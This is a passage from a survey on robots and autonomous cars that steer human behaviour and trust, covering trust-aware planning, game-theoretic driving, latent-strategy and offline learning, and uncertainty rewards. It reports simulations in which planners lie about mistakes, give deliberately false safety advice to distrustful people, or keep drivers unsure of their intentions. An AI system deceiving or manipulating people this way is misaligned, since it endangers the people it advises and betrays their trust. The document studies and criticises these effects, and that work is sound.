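None of this shows that honesty would have been enough in the smoke-filled hallway, where people had watched the robot fail and some had heard that it was broken. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the 2016 researchers concluded that robots in dangerous places must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". A robot that has lost its way could switch off its lights and lower its pointing arms, which would leave people no guidance to over-trust.

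### Rewarding trust, and leaving it out

Making trust the robot's goal can lead it to avoid risks worth taking. Suppose the robot can handle the can 70% of the time. Trying is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.2 points, so it should try if the person will let it. In the invented trust figures used earlier, a success moves trust of 6 up to 6.4 and a failure moves it down to 4.5. Trying leaves trust at 5.83 on average, so a trust-maximising robot would not try, even though this person would let it. For someone whose trust is only 2, trying raises trust to 2.75 on average, so the robot would try, even though this person is likely to stop it.

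Such a robot also has an incentive to lie. In the hospital delivery study by Mangalindan and colleagues, denying a mistake preserved high trust better than any other message. One denial was "The problem was with the room info given to me." A planner that optimizes only for trust would choose that message whether or not it was true.

Leaving trust out of the reward causes a different problem. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that searches 15 sites ahead of a person and advises them whether to put on heavy protective gear. Each outcome has a penalty that combines injury and lost time. If there is a threat, the penalty is 61 with gear and 110 without it. If there is none, it is 50 with gear and 6 without it. Wearing the gear therefore has the lower expected penalty when the chance of a threat is above about 47%.

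As in the earlier model with two running totals, trust, t, is the share of the person's experiences that were good. The person follows the robot's advice with probability t. Guo and colleagues compare two models of what the person does the rest of the time.

- In the disuse model, the person ignores the robot and decides from the intelligence they had beforehand.
- In the reverse psychology model, the person does the opposite of what the robot advises.

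Suppose trust is 0.2 and the robot detects a likely threat. Under the reverse-psychology model, a person who doesn't trust the robot does the opposite of what it advises, so honest advice to wear the gear works one time in five, while false advice to leave it off gets the person to wear it four times in five. If the threat turns out to be real, the false advice also lowers trust further, which makes the person even more predictable. The robot can therefore influence a very distrustful person as reliably as a very trusting one. It has the least influence over someone whose trust is 0.5, who is equally likely to follow the advice or do the opposite.

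When trust is at 0.5, the robot could move it in either direction. Guo and colleagues count a success as 10 units of good experience and a failure as 20 units of bad. From 100 units of each, a success raises trust to 0.52 and a failure lowers it to 0.45. Because trust falls faster than it rises, the robot gives bad advice on purpose. It manipulates people, though no one programmed it to, because its reward covers only injury and time and its model assumes that it can get people to take one action by recommending the opposite.

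Under the disuse model, false advice gains nothing, and an accurate robot benefits from being trusted. (If its sensors are worse than the person's own information, the best policy values low trust more highly, which is reasonable.)

To correct the manipulation, Guo and colleagues add a bonus at site k whenever the robot's action gains trust:

R′(k) = R(k) + λ(k), with λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k))

The bonus is about 30 at the first site, 6 at the fifth and 0.5 at the tenth. A wrong decision about the gear costs 44 or 49, so the early bonuses are large enough to matter, and they fade once trust has had time to grow. These are the average results when the robot is accurate and trust starts at 0.33:

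| Robot's model of the person | Reward | Score if the person does the opposite | Score if the person decides alone | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite | Mission only | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Does the opposite | With trust bonus | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Decides alone | Mission only | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |
| Decides alone | With trust bonus | −877 | −713 | 0.48 |

With a contrary person, the bonus lowers the score by 65 points, and trust ends up barely higher than it began. But if the robot has misjudged someone who would have decided alone, the bonus raises the score by 46 points, so it works rather like insurance against a wrong model of the person. When trust starts at 0.67, the bonus lowers the score very little. The robot still manipulates a distrustful person at the last site, because there is no future trust to protect.

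These results all come from simulation. Guo and colleagues cite research on reverse psychology between people but did not test whether people respond to robots this way. A designer who isn't sure has good reason to assume disuse, because a robot using that model gains nothing by giving false advice.

In the simulation, the robot receives the bonus when its advice matches what the person finds at the site, so the bonus rewards accurate advice. But the general formula rewards any action that gains trust, which would include flattery or a false denial in a task where those gained trust.

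### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose that robots should keep trust at a level that is good enough for the job, rather than seek the most trust or pursue the best score whatever the consequences. They call this trust satisficing. They have in mind teams like firefighters searching a building with several robots, where the people may never have worked with these robots before.

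The amount of trust a team needs changes during a mission. A slow rover mapping an empty building needs little trust and can work by itself, while an unreliable drone flying near civilians needs much more. When trust doesn't match the task, the team can build or repair trust, lower it with a timely warning if the task is becoming too hard for the robot, or give a person more control so that less trust is required.

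The table-clearing model doesn't include that last option. A robot that breaks nine glasses out of ten should give the glass to the person rather than adjust the person's trust until they do the right thing at the right moment. The grocery-shelf robot did something similar when it asked for help.

Webb and Hunt propose that the team agree before a mission when control should change hands and who is responsible after it does. During the mission, each robot would keep estimating how far it can rely on its teammates and how far they trust it. It would base these estimates on behaviour, such as how often people override it or how closely they watch it. In an earlier experiment with 22 people, changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most.

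Nobody has yet tested this framework as a whole. It also leaves a gap, because trust can be high enough for people to cooperate and still be higher than the robot deserves, as it was in the smoke. Warnings are supposed to deal with that, but they depend on the robot, or someone watching it, noticing that the task has become too hard. Webb and Hunt also recommend "trust priming", which means shaping how people think of the robot before a mission. They intend this as training in what the robot can do and where it may fail. But they also cite a finding that what people hear about a chatbot beforehand changes how trustworthy it seems, so a briefing could make a poor robot seem good enough.

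## Learning how people respond to the robot

Each robot described so far relied on a model of people that researchers had built for one task. They assumed that HERB's partner would either copy the robot or carry on as before, and that the person in the table-clearing task would weigh up the points at stake. Such models are hard to write for tasks like driving, where people can respond in many more ways. Researchers can instead estimate what a person wants and have the robot predict the response that best achieves it, let the robot learn people's strategies over repeated encounters, or train it on recordings of people working together.

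### Planning around the best response

An autonomous car and a human driver behind it affect each other, so one way to predict the driver is to treat the two as players in a game. The usual solution is an equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, argues against this approach because computing an equilibrium is intractable, a game between two sides with different aims has many equilibria, and people don't seem to make everyday decisions this way.

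A Stackelberg model is simpler. The robot moves first and the person gives their best response. If the robot's plan is u_R, the model predicts that the person will choose

u_H*(u_R) = the plan u_H that maximizes R_H(u_R, u_H)

where R_H is the person's total reward. The robot therefore chooses

u_R* = the plan u_R that maximizes R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R))

where R_R is the robot's own total reward. Researchers call this a nested optimization, because the robot has to solve the person's problem before it can score any plan of its own.

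Suppose that an autonomous car travels at r metres per second and a person drives behind it at h. In this invented example, the driver would like to do 30 but also to match the car in front:

R_H = −(h − 30)² − (h − r)²

The driver's best response is halfway between the two, h = (30 + r) / 2, so they slow by 1 m/s for every 2 m/s that the car slows. The car would also like to do 30, but its designers want the driver to slow to 20, perhaps because of roadworks ahead:

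R_R = −(r − 30)² − (h − 20)²

If the car treated the driver's speed as fixed, it would stay at 30. When it accounts for the driver's response, its best speed is 26, and the driver slows to 28. The car's reward rises from −100 to −80, and the driver's falls from 0 to −8.

Real plans are long sequences of steering and acceleration. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes how a car can handle them in close to real time. The program calculates how the driver's best plan would shift if the car's plan changed slightly (in the example above, it shifts half as much as the car's) and uses this to improve the car's plan. The car replans at every step.

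The program also needs R_H, the human's reward function. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) models it as a weighted sum of features such as the car's distance from lane boundaries and from other cars. The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that best explains how people drove in a simulator.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, used this method to make a car change what drivers do. The car merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to make them move to a third, and reversed slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. The reversing came out of the optimization and wasn't programmed as a signal. It worked because a driver has less reason to wait for a car that is moving away. The researchers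 also tested the method on people in a driving simulator. According to Dragan, the results suggested that the car earned significantly more reward than one that treated drivers as moving obstacles.

That result measures the car's reward, not the drivers', and the designers had chosen the effects in advance. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) points out that the designers rewarded the car for slowing the driver by including the negative square of the driver's speed in its reward. The planner then computed how to slow the driver.

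The same mathematics can also be used to help the person. Dragan describes a robot that hands someone an object, such as a mug, to put down somewhere else. People tend to grip it in whatever way is most comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to twist their arm or change their grip to put it down. The robot can hold the mug so that the most comfortable grip now is also a good one later. Its reward is the person's comfort, so this counts as guidance, and the person doesn't have to give up anything they wanted.

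Best-response planning fails when the model of the person is wrong. If the driver in the example changes lanes and stays at 30, the car that slowed to 26 scores −116, which is worse than if it had not slowed down. The model also assumes that people take the robot's plan as fixed, so it cannot represent a driver who tries to change that plan, such as one who speeds up to stop a car from merging.

A car that plans only a few seconds ahead can fail to complete a maneuver. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), a car with a short-range planner overtook a human-driven car but never merged in front of it, while two versions with an added long-range planner did both. Traffic makes the computation harder. The simulations in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) included 20 cars, but the nested optimization handled them one at a time,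 pairing each with only one other car.

A driver's responses may also depend on how the other car behaves. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula directly to people's acceleration in a simulator. Drivers' responses differed significantly between a car that yielded, one that didn't, and one that reacted to them. A model fitted to people's behavior around a car that yields may therefore predict poorly how they will respond to one that doesn't.

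### Acting to find out what someone wants

Drivers differ in how much they care about speed, and the same driver may be alert one day and distracted the next. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) treated the driver's reward as hidden and had the car act in ways that would reveal it. For example, the car might inch forward at an intersection to see whether the other driver lets it through. This worked significantly better than passively observing the driver.

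A robot that only observes people can become confident in a wrong belief about what they want. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes an autonomous car that holds up a driver who would like to go faster. If the car only watches, it sees the driver traveling at the car's own speed, 19.86 m/s, and becomes increasingly confident that the driver wants to go that speed. A car that probed for the driver's desired speed learned that they wanted to go faster and helped them merge into a faster lane, which raised their speed by 20%.

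In September 2026, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, extended this idea to tasks with many steps. Their robot has a list of goals the person might have and, for each goal, a set of ways in which someone might pursue it. It looks for "critical decision points", which are situations where different goals call for different next actions. The score of a situation s is

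M(s) = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ)

where the sum runs over every pair of goals, πᵢ is the predicted next action under goal i (as a set of probabilities), and D measures how much two predictions differ. Let D be 0 for identical predictions and 1 for completely different ones. If four goals call for four different actions, the situation scores 6, one for each pair. If all four call for the same action, it scores 0 and the robot learns nothing from watching.

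In the collaborative test, a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 meals, and only the person knows which. Many recipes start the same way. The robot does the steps that many meals share, which leaves the person with steps that reveal the meal. For example, if the robot has narrowed the choice to oatmeal or a parfait, it fetches a spoon, which both meals need, and leaves the person to fetch either salt for the oatmeal or sugar for the parfait.

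To choose an action, the robot looks four moves ahead and considers the five most likely actions at each move. It weighs how useful each sequence would be across many recipes against how much it would reveal. A version that considered only general usefulness guessed the meal well but wasted steps, while one that considered only the effect on the robot's belief wasted fewer steps but guessed poorly.

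A meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake. In simulation, Ghose and colleagues compared how many extra steps four methods needed:

| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history of the task | 0.70 |
| Maximizing information about the goal | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring history | 9.46 |
| Updating a belief without trying to influence the person | 11.0 |

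The robot usually stopped guessing wrong about halfway through the meal. The gap between the methods is large, but the simulated cooks were programs that followed a recipe, made no mistakes and never changed plans. They also had to act, even when a real cook who saw that the robot had fetched the spoon, the bowl and the water might stand back and let it continue. The method depends on those actions being informative. In a test on a real robot, one of the researchers played the cook for two recipes. The method needed one extra step for the first and three for the second, while the other methods needed seven to ten.

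The competitive test was a game of hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots, one autonomous and one controlled by a human. The hider follows one of several possible routes and makes an evasive move whenever it sees the seeker. If the seeker only chases the hider, it keeps triggering evasive moves, which conceal the route. With the new method, the seeker shows itself briefly, steers the hider towards a place where the possible routes split, and then moves out of sight to watch which one the hider takes.

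This method caught the hider sooner than the alternatives in all four simulated environments. In a laboratory version, where a researcher steered the hider along six set routes, it took 27 time steps on average, while chasing took 24 more and searching at random took 39 more. Neither test included an opponent who could notice the trick and change route. Ghose and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a fixed goal and a ready-made list of ways to pursue it.

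The kitchen robot changes the order in which people do things so that it can help with the meal they chose, whereas HERB tried to change the choice itself. The hide-and-seek robot uses the same technique as the kitchen robot, but to defeat the person, so revealing a goal helps someone only if the robot then works towards that goal.

### Learning strategies from repeated encounters

Another approach doesn't use the person's reward at all. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an autonomous car that meets the same commuter every day. If the car brakes for no apparent reason, the commuter may drive around it the next day. The car needs to predict whether the commuter will follow or avoid it, and how its driving today will affect that, but it doesn't need to know why the commuter reacts that way.

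Xie and colleagues represent this with a latent strategy, z, a short list of numbers that summarizes how the other side will behave in the next encounter. Their method, LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), has three parts, all of them neural networks:

1. An encoder takes the robot's record of the last encounter, including what it did and what rewards it received, and produces eight numbers, z.
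2. A decoder uses z to predict what will happen in the next encounter when the robot takes a given action in a given situation. If the predictions are poor, training adjusts both networks.
3. A policy chooses the robot's actions from the current situation and z.

The decoder can predict well only if z contains useful information about the other agent, so training pushes the encoder to put that information there, and nobody has to label the strategies.

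The robot learns to influence people because the policy's reward covers all future encounters. Suppose a car gets a reward of 5 for braking hard in front of a commuter who is following it. The commuter then avoids the car, which gets only 1 in each later encounter. If the car slows gently instead, it gets 3 and the commuter keeps following. A policy that maximized only the current encounter's reward would brake hard. With a discount factor of 0.9 per encounter, braking hard is worth 5 + 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 14, while slowing gently every time is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30.

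In a test of LILI, two robot arms played air hockey. One learned to block shots, while the other aimed away from where the first had last blocked. An arm moving at random blocked 18% of shots. An arm trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, without latent strategies, learned to guard one half of the table and blocked 44%. With LILI, the arm blocked 91% of the last 100 shots.

Blocks on the left earned a bonus, so the robot also had a reason to attract shots there. A version of LILI that considered only the current encounter faced shots spread evenly across left, middle and right, while the full version drew 41% of shots to the left. The opponent always changed its target, so the robot could have drawn at most about 50% there. This influence raised the average reward from 1.00 to 1.15 per encounter, so most of LILI's advantage over ordinary learning came from predicting the opponent rather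 than influencing it.

The full version did not work with people because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when people shot less precisely than a robot. Xie and colleagues therefore tested the version without long-term influence against one expert, who also aimed away from the last block. It stopped 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 for ordinary learning. A model learned from a robot can evidently help predict a person who plays by the same rule, but this test involved no attempt to influence anyone.

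Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, rewarded the robot for getting its partner to settle on one strategy, because a partner who keeps switching is hard to learn from. This helped the robot learn the task more efficiently in simulated driving, communication and object handling. With a human partner, a stable strategy is good only if the strategy itself is good. A robot rewarded only for stability would have no incentive to correct a worker who always lifts a box awkwardly, so any incentive to improve the lift would have to come from the task reward.

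People also differ in how they change their strategies. After a near miss, one driver becomes cautious while another becomes aggressive. Parekh and colleagues designed *RILI* (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent, 2022) to handle these differences. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) explains that the robot predicts its partner's next strategy from several previous encounters, even though the partner's rule for choosing strategies may be changing.

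The researchers first trained the robot with four kinds of simulated partner and then tested it with people. For each of the three ways people responded, the reward settled at a higher level than with SILI, the stability-seeking method. This is better evidence than the air-hockey match that learned influence can carry over from simulated partners to people. However, the researchers assigned participants these ways of responding because they feared everyone would otherwise behave alike. The variety the robot handled may therefore be tidier than the variety among people who choose their own responses.

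Learning latent strategies takes many encounters. LILI's reported scores come from the last 100 or 200 encounters of a longer training run, and few people would put up with hundreds of encounters while a robot learns by trial and error. In practice, most training uses simulated partners, so someone still has to specify how people might respond. LILI also assumes that a person keeps one strategy for a whole encounter, so it can't represent a driver who gives up on the car halfway through.

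### Learning from recordings of people

Recordings let researchers study people's real responses without having an untrained robot experiment on them. At their simplest, they can show which robot actions affect people at all. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions*, recorded about 15 minutes of conversation between six people and the operator of a remote-controlled robot. They then looked for times when the robot's past movements helped predict a person's distance from it. People tended to step back after the robot finished approaching, but moved forward as soon as it began to retreat. A robot would still need to learn which of these responses was useful.

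Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) point out in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* that best-response models, which assume people choose the best response to the robot's actions, suit people who already act almost as well as they can. Guidance is most useful when people act less well because they lack information or coordinate badly, and such mistakes are hard to write into a simulator. They therefore trained a program only on recordings of pairs of people playing a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup.

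Offline reinforcement learning works backwards through the recordings to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to, and that situation may also appear in recordings of other pairs.

Suppose a soup served by the partner is worth 20 points, with no discounting. In ten recordings, a plate lies on the counter beside a player, and in six of them the player picks it up and serves the soup, so that situation is worth 12 points on average. In another recording, someone picks up a plate by mistake, puts it down near their partner and goes to fetch onions. The partner ignores it. The program still assigns about 12 points to putting the plate there, because doing so leads to the situation that averaged 12. No recorded player used a plate to get their partner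 to serve, but the program derives the tactic by combining the recording of a plate being put near a partner with those of players serving when a plate was beside them. A program that just imitated people would put the plate there only as often as they did by mistake.

This can go wrong if the program overrates actions that nobody tried. Hong and colleagues use a method called conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty of

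c · (log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec))

where a_rec is the recorded action, the sum runs over all possible actions, and c sets the strength of the penalty. If the recorded action has a value of 12 and an untried one has a value of 15, the penalty is about 3.05c. If the untried action's value is 8, the penalty is only 0.02c. Training therefore pushes down the value of untried actions. The plate tactic survives because people had recorded every step of it, though never in that order.

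Joining recordings also assumes that people respond to a plate the same way however it got there. If the six players picked it up because they were already on their way to serve, putting a plate beside someone with other plans may achieve little. Only a test with people can show whether the assumption holds.

In the first test, the program learned from 25 recorded rounds of 1,200 steps each. In five of those rounds, one player earned a small reward, unknown to the other, for moving ingredients onto counters. The researchers then changed the scoring so that in one kitchen a soup earned double if the human delivered it, and in another it earned double if it contained only tomatoes. Ten people played alongside the program and the comparison methods, giving 30 rounds of 400 steps for each method in each kitchen.

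The program scored higher than two imitation methods and a method trained with simulated partners, under both the normal and the changed scoring. In one round, it put a plate near its partner and left to fetch ingredients, and the partner dropped an onion to serve the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that this tactic did not appear in the recordings. They also found that pairs scored much higher in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, which they take as a sign that coordination improved. This evidence is weaker because any pair spends some of the first 100 steps filling empty pots.

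A second test added a latent strategy, which the program estimated from the last four situations and used to choose its actions. The estimate could therefore change during a round. Soups made only of tomatoes again earned double. When the partner headed for the onions, the program stood in the way, and when they turned to the tomatoes, it went back to its own work. It scored higher than an adapted form of LILI, plain offline learning, and a version that only remembered recent situations.

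As a control, the researchers also paired each program with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. All the programs scored about the same, so the extra points with real partners must have come largely from people changing what they did. But the recordings for this test already contained attempts at influence, because the researchers had told one player in each pair about the bonus. The first test shows that a program can put together a new tactic, and the second shows that it can adapt a tactic to the person. Hong and colleagues have not yet combined the two.

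They also warn that a program with the wrong objective would steer people towards worse results just as easily. In the tomato task, partners pursuing the ordinary score had no reason to avoid onions and saw only a cook who kept getting in their way.

### Where trust enters

The three approaches ask for different things from designers and make different assumptions about people:

| | Best response | Latent strategy | Offline learning |
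|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Examples of people doing the task, plus a list of what they might care about | Hundreds of encounters, mostly with simulated partners | Recordings of pairs of people, 20 to 25 rounds in the cooking tests |
| Assumption about the person | Does what is best for them, given the robot's plan | Changes strategy between encounters in a way the robot can learn | Responds like the people in the recordings |
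| Tests of influence on people | Drivers in a simulator | Participants with assigned ways of responding | Ten players of a cooking game |
| Place for trust | None, unless designers add it to the person's reward | Inside z, mixed with everything else | Only as far as it affected how the recorded people played |

Unlike the trust-POMDP, none of these methods estimates trust separately. A best-response car treats each encounter in isolation, so it isn't penalized for a driver's resentment. The cooking program optimizes only for points, and Hong and colleagues report no ratings of how people felt about a partner who blocked their path.

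Latent-strategy learning gives the robot some reason to protect trust. In the commuter example, the car slows gently because it would earn less reward later if the commuter stopped following it. Xie and colleagues describe this as establishing trust. But the latent strategy z only predicts behavior, and a commuter who trusts the car may drive the same way as one who has given up trying to pass it. Like HERB, the car would protect trust only when losing it would change what the person does.

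For a short encounter in which people's aims are obvious, such as two cars meeting at an intersection, a best-response model needs the least data about the person. Recordings are more useful in cooperative work because they contain the mistakes that guidance should correct. A robot that will meet the same person many times needs something like a latent strategy, since the other two methods cannot represent what the person remembers from last time. Even latent-strategy methods usually assume that people keep changing in the same way, and Sagheb and colleagues found that drivers gradually stopped yielding to a best-response car as they got used to it.

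## What happens when people learn to expect the influence

Sagheb and colleagues measured this loss of influence in two versions of one study, first online and then in a driving simulator. Each participant met an autonomous car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car planned around the driver's best response and treated every encounter as if it were the first. Its designers rewarded it for slowing the driver down.

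The 45 online participants watched an animation of the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. They passed significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first (p < 0.001). The change was clear on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout (p = 0.248), where people rarely yielded even at first. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought they had the right of way there.

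Another ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. They first practiced on empty roads until they scored like experts, so that later gains would not just reflect better driving. The researchers measured how far each driver got along the road in a fixed time. In all three settings, drivers got further in the last encounter than in the first. The statistical evidence was strongest at the roundabout, where the online study had found no clear change. This may be because online participants could only yield or pass, while drivers could also slow down out of caution without yielding.

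Ten drivers are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but both groups changed in the same direction. The study had no comparison car that didn't try to influence drivers, so some of the change could come from people growing bolder around any autonomous car they are used to.

Traffic data suggest that drivers treat autonomous cars differently on real roads. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cases in which a driver cut in front of a Waymo autonomous car with 3,172 in which a driver cut in front of a human-driven car nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of the human-driven cars. The difference is small relative to the spread (d = −0.22), but it remained among cars moving at similar speeds. But gaps of less than 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo cars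 (9.1%, against 14.4%).

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they know will give way, or they may have judged correctly that its reliable braking makes a smaller gap safe. Speed may also matter, because drivers who cut in front of the Waymo car were typically going 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h for the others. The gap behind them was therefore opening faster, and the extra speed would make up the missing two metres in a little over two seconds. The data don't follow individual drivers from one encounter to the next, so they can't show whether anyone learned.

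### Modeling how people change their rules

Sagheb and colleagues blame the fading on a fixed model of the person. The best-response car expects a merge to have the same effect on the twelfth encounter as on the first. Their remedy is to give the model two hidden variables that change at different speeds:

- z, the fast variable, is the person's current strategy, such as driving cautiously or aggressively.
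- φ, the slow variable, stands for the rules by which that strategy changes, such as "slow down when the car merges" or "speed up when the car merges".

If s is the visible state (the positions and speeds of both cars), and a_R and a_H are the actions of the robot and the human, then

a_H = π(s, z)

z′ = g(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)

φ′ = ℓ(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

The first line gives the person's action, the second their next strategy, and the third their next set of rules. Together with the robot's reward, these define a MOMDP. The robot observes s and the person's last action, maintains a belief over z and φ, and seeks the policy with the highest total reward over the series of encounters.

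In an invented example, a driver who follows the first rule yields to 90% of merges and one who follows the second yields to 20%. The car starts with a 90% probability that the driver follows the first rule. That probability falls to 53% after one refusal to yield and to 12% after a second. A car whose model contained only the first rule would attribute both refusals to chance and keep merging.

The full model also includes how the car's own actions change φ. If every merge has a one-in-ten chance of permanently turning a yielding driver into a resisting one, the car can expect about ten merges before that happens, so it should save them for when they matter.

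Sagheb and colleagues show that earlier methods are simplified versions of this model. Best-response planning replaces z with the robot's own planned actions and drops φ. Because the robot knows its own plan, nothing is hidden, and the MOMDP becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. The latent-strategy methods keep z but freeze φ (φ′ = φ). They also assume that the robot will learn the hidden variables at the next step whatever it does, so it has no reason to act just to gain information and can work from a single best estimate instead of a full belief.

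HERB's planner fits the same scheme. The person's mode is the fast variable, and the planner treats the rule by which it changes, adaptability (α), as constant. But adaptability had apparently changed in the people who learned that HERB gives way and then held out again in the hallway.

Even with φ in the model, someone has to specify which rules a person might follow and what could make them switch. In one simulation, the driver began by responding to the car. After the car had merged in more than three of the last six encounters, the driver started to act first and expect the car to respond. After a collision, the driver went back to responding. The robot's φ had the same two values, "plays first" and "plays second". Over 100 encounters, the robot with the two-variable model held drivers back more and had fewer collisions than the best-response robot. This confirms that a suitable model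 of adaptation helps, but finding one for real people is harder.

The two-variable model also beat a latent-strategy method in three other simulated tasks: trapping an opponent on a circle, passing another car, and reaching for the same object as a partner. The latent-strategy robot learned how its partner was behaving but had to start over whenever the partner's rules changed.

### Rewarding uncertainty

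The two-variable MOMDP quickly becomes too hard to solve as the number of possible states and actions grows. Sagheb and colleagues therefore derive a simpler version that looks only one belief update ahead. Here z is the person's own reward, and φ is the person's belief about the robot's reward. The robot assumes that everything hidden will become visible two steps from now, and maximizes

task reward + λ · H(φ′)

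H is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

The sum runs over the possibilities the person is considering. H is 1 if they think the robot is equally likely to care or not care about avoiding collisions, 0.47 if they are 90% sure either way, and 0 if they are certain. The designer chooses the weight λ. With λ = 2, an action that earns 5 points but leaves the person 90% sure scores 5.94. An action that earns 4.5 points and leaves them completely unsure scores 6.5, so the robot would give up half a point to keep them unsure.

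*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) proposed this reward directly, before the framework existed, and said that robots may "mislead" people to keep their influence. The study compared the reward with two other ways of making a car less predictable: adding random noise to its actions and rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar situations. Two of the five kinds of simulated driver were trained to imitate real drivers from the fading study, one from early encounters and one from late ones. The uncertainty reward held back every kind of driver more than plain best-response planning or noise did.

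#### The drone study

The researchers then tested the uncertainty reward on 11 people who walked back and forth across a room, fetching blocks to build a tower. A drone flew across their path, with a reward for crossing quickly without a collision. Each person encountered two versions of the drone, 25 times each. The best-response drone always backed off when the person came within a fixed distance. The drone with the uncertainty reward switched at random between backing off early and holding its course until the person was closer.

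The best-response drone spent significantly more time in reverse (p < 0.001), which the researchers count as less influence. But their test treated hundreds of encounters from only 11 people as independent, so the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The study also didn't test a drone that always held its course until people were close. Such a drone would be bold and predictable, and without it we can't tell how much of the benefit came from uncertainty and how much from boldness.

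The study is even weaker evidence about whether the influence fades. People seemed to insist on going first more often as they got to know the best-response drone, but the difference between its first eight and last eight encounters was not significant. The reported p-value of 0.09 appears to be one-sided, and the usual two-sided value would be about 0.18. The researchers report no ratings of how people felt about either drone.

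#### The driving study

The later driving study tested the two-variable model itself, using a solver that samples possible futures. Twenty people drove in the simulator and met each of three cars 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, for 180 encounters per person. One car used best-response planning, the second did the same with random noise added to its actions, and the third used the two-variable model. The designers again rewarded all three for slowing the driver and avoiding collisions.

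All three cars slowed people down or made them yield at first. People then learned to counter the best-response and noisy cars, but the third car was still crossing the intersection ahead of drivers at the end. Averaged over all encounters, it held drivers back more than either of the others, both at the intersection and on the highway (p < 0.001). It also had fewer collisions than either at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway. The statistical tests compared these averages, not the trend over time, so the claim that the influence lasted depends on the plotted results and sample trajectories.

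After driving with each car, participants rated on a seven-point scale how predictable its response was and how much they had changed their own inputs because of it. They found the two-variable car harder to predict than the best-response car (p < 0.05) and the noisy car (p < 0.001), and felt they had to change their inputs more than with either. The comparison with the noisy car suggests that random jitter in the steering doesn't necessarily make a car hard to predict, because people can still see that it is about to merge.

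Neither statement was about trust. Someone who agreed that they changed their inputs might have been cooperating with a car they found sensible or avoiding one they found alarming.

### A car that weighs influence against trust

In July 2026, Mun and colleagues addressed the missing question about trust with the Belief-Aware Influence and Trust controller (BAIT). It keeps the two hidden variables but gives them narrower meanings. The slow variable, φ, is how the driver sees the autonomous car, on a scale from 0 (assertive) to 1 (defensive). The fast variable, z, is the weight the driver currently puts on progress and on safety. The driver gradually puts more weight on progress if the car seems defensive, and more on safety if it seems assertive.

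BAIT tracks both with a particle filter, a method that represents a belief by a set of weighted guesses. It holds 20 guesses about φ and, for each of them, 50 guesses about z. The driver's steering and acceleration give evidence about z and, through z, about φ. The autonomous car's recent merging gives more direct evidence about φ, because a driver who has just seen the car push in will probably expect it to do so again. BAIT uses the merging evidence only when the autonomous car is ahead of the driver's car and within 25 metres of it.

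BAIT keeps a running estimate of how strongly the driver expects the car to yield. At each step, the new estimate is three quarters of the old one plus one quarter of a value based on how the car just moved. That value is 0 for a completely assertive merge, so one such step lowers an estimate of 0.8 to 0.6, and a second lowers it to 0.45.

#### Two costs and a limit

The planner combines two costs:

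influence cost = 0.8 · (1 − H)² + 0.2 · φ²

trust cost = 0.9 · H² + 0.1 · (1 − φ)²

H is again the entropy, this time of the driver's belief about whether the car will yield. The total is β times the influence cost plus (1 − β) times the trust cost, where β runs from 0 for trust only to 1 for influence only. These are the costs for three possible beliefs:

| Driver's belief that the car will yield (φ) | Entropy (H) | Influence cost | Trust cost |
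|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

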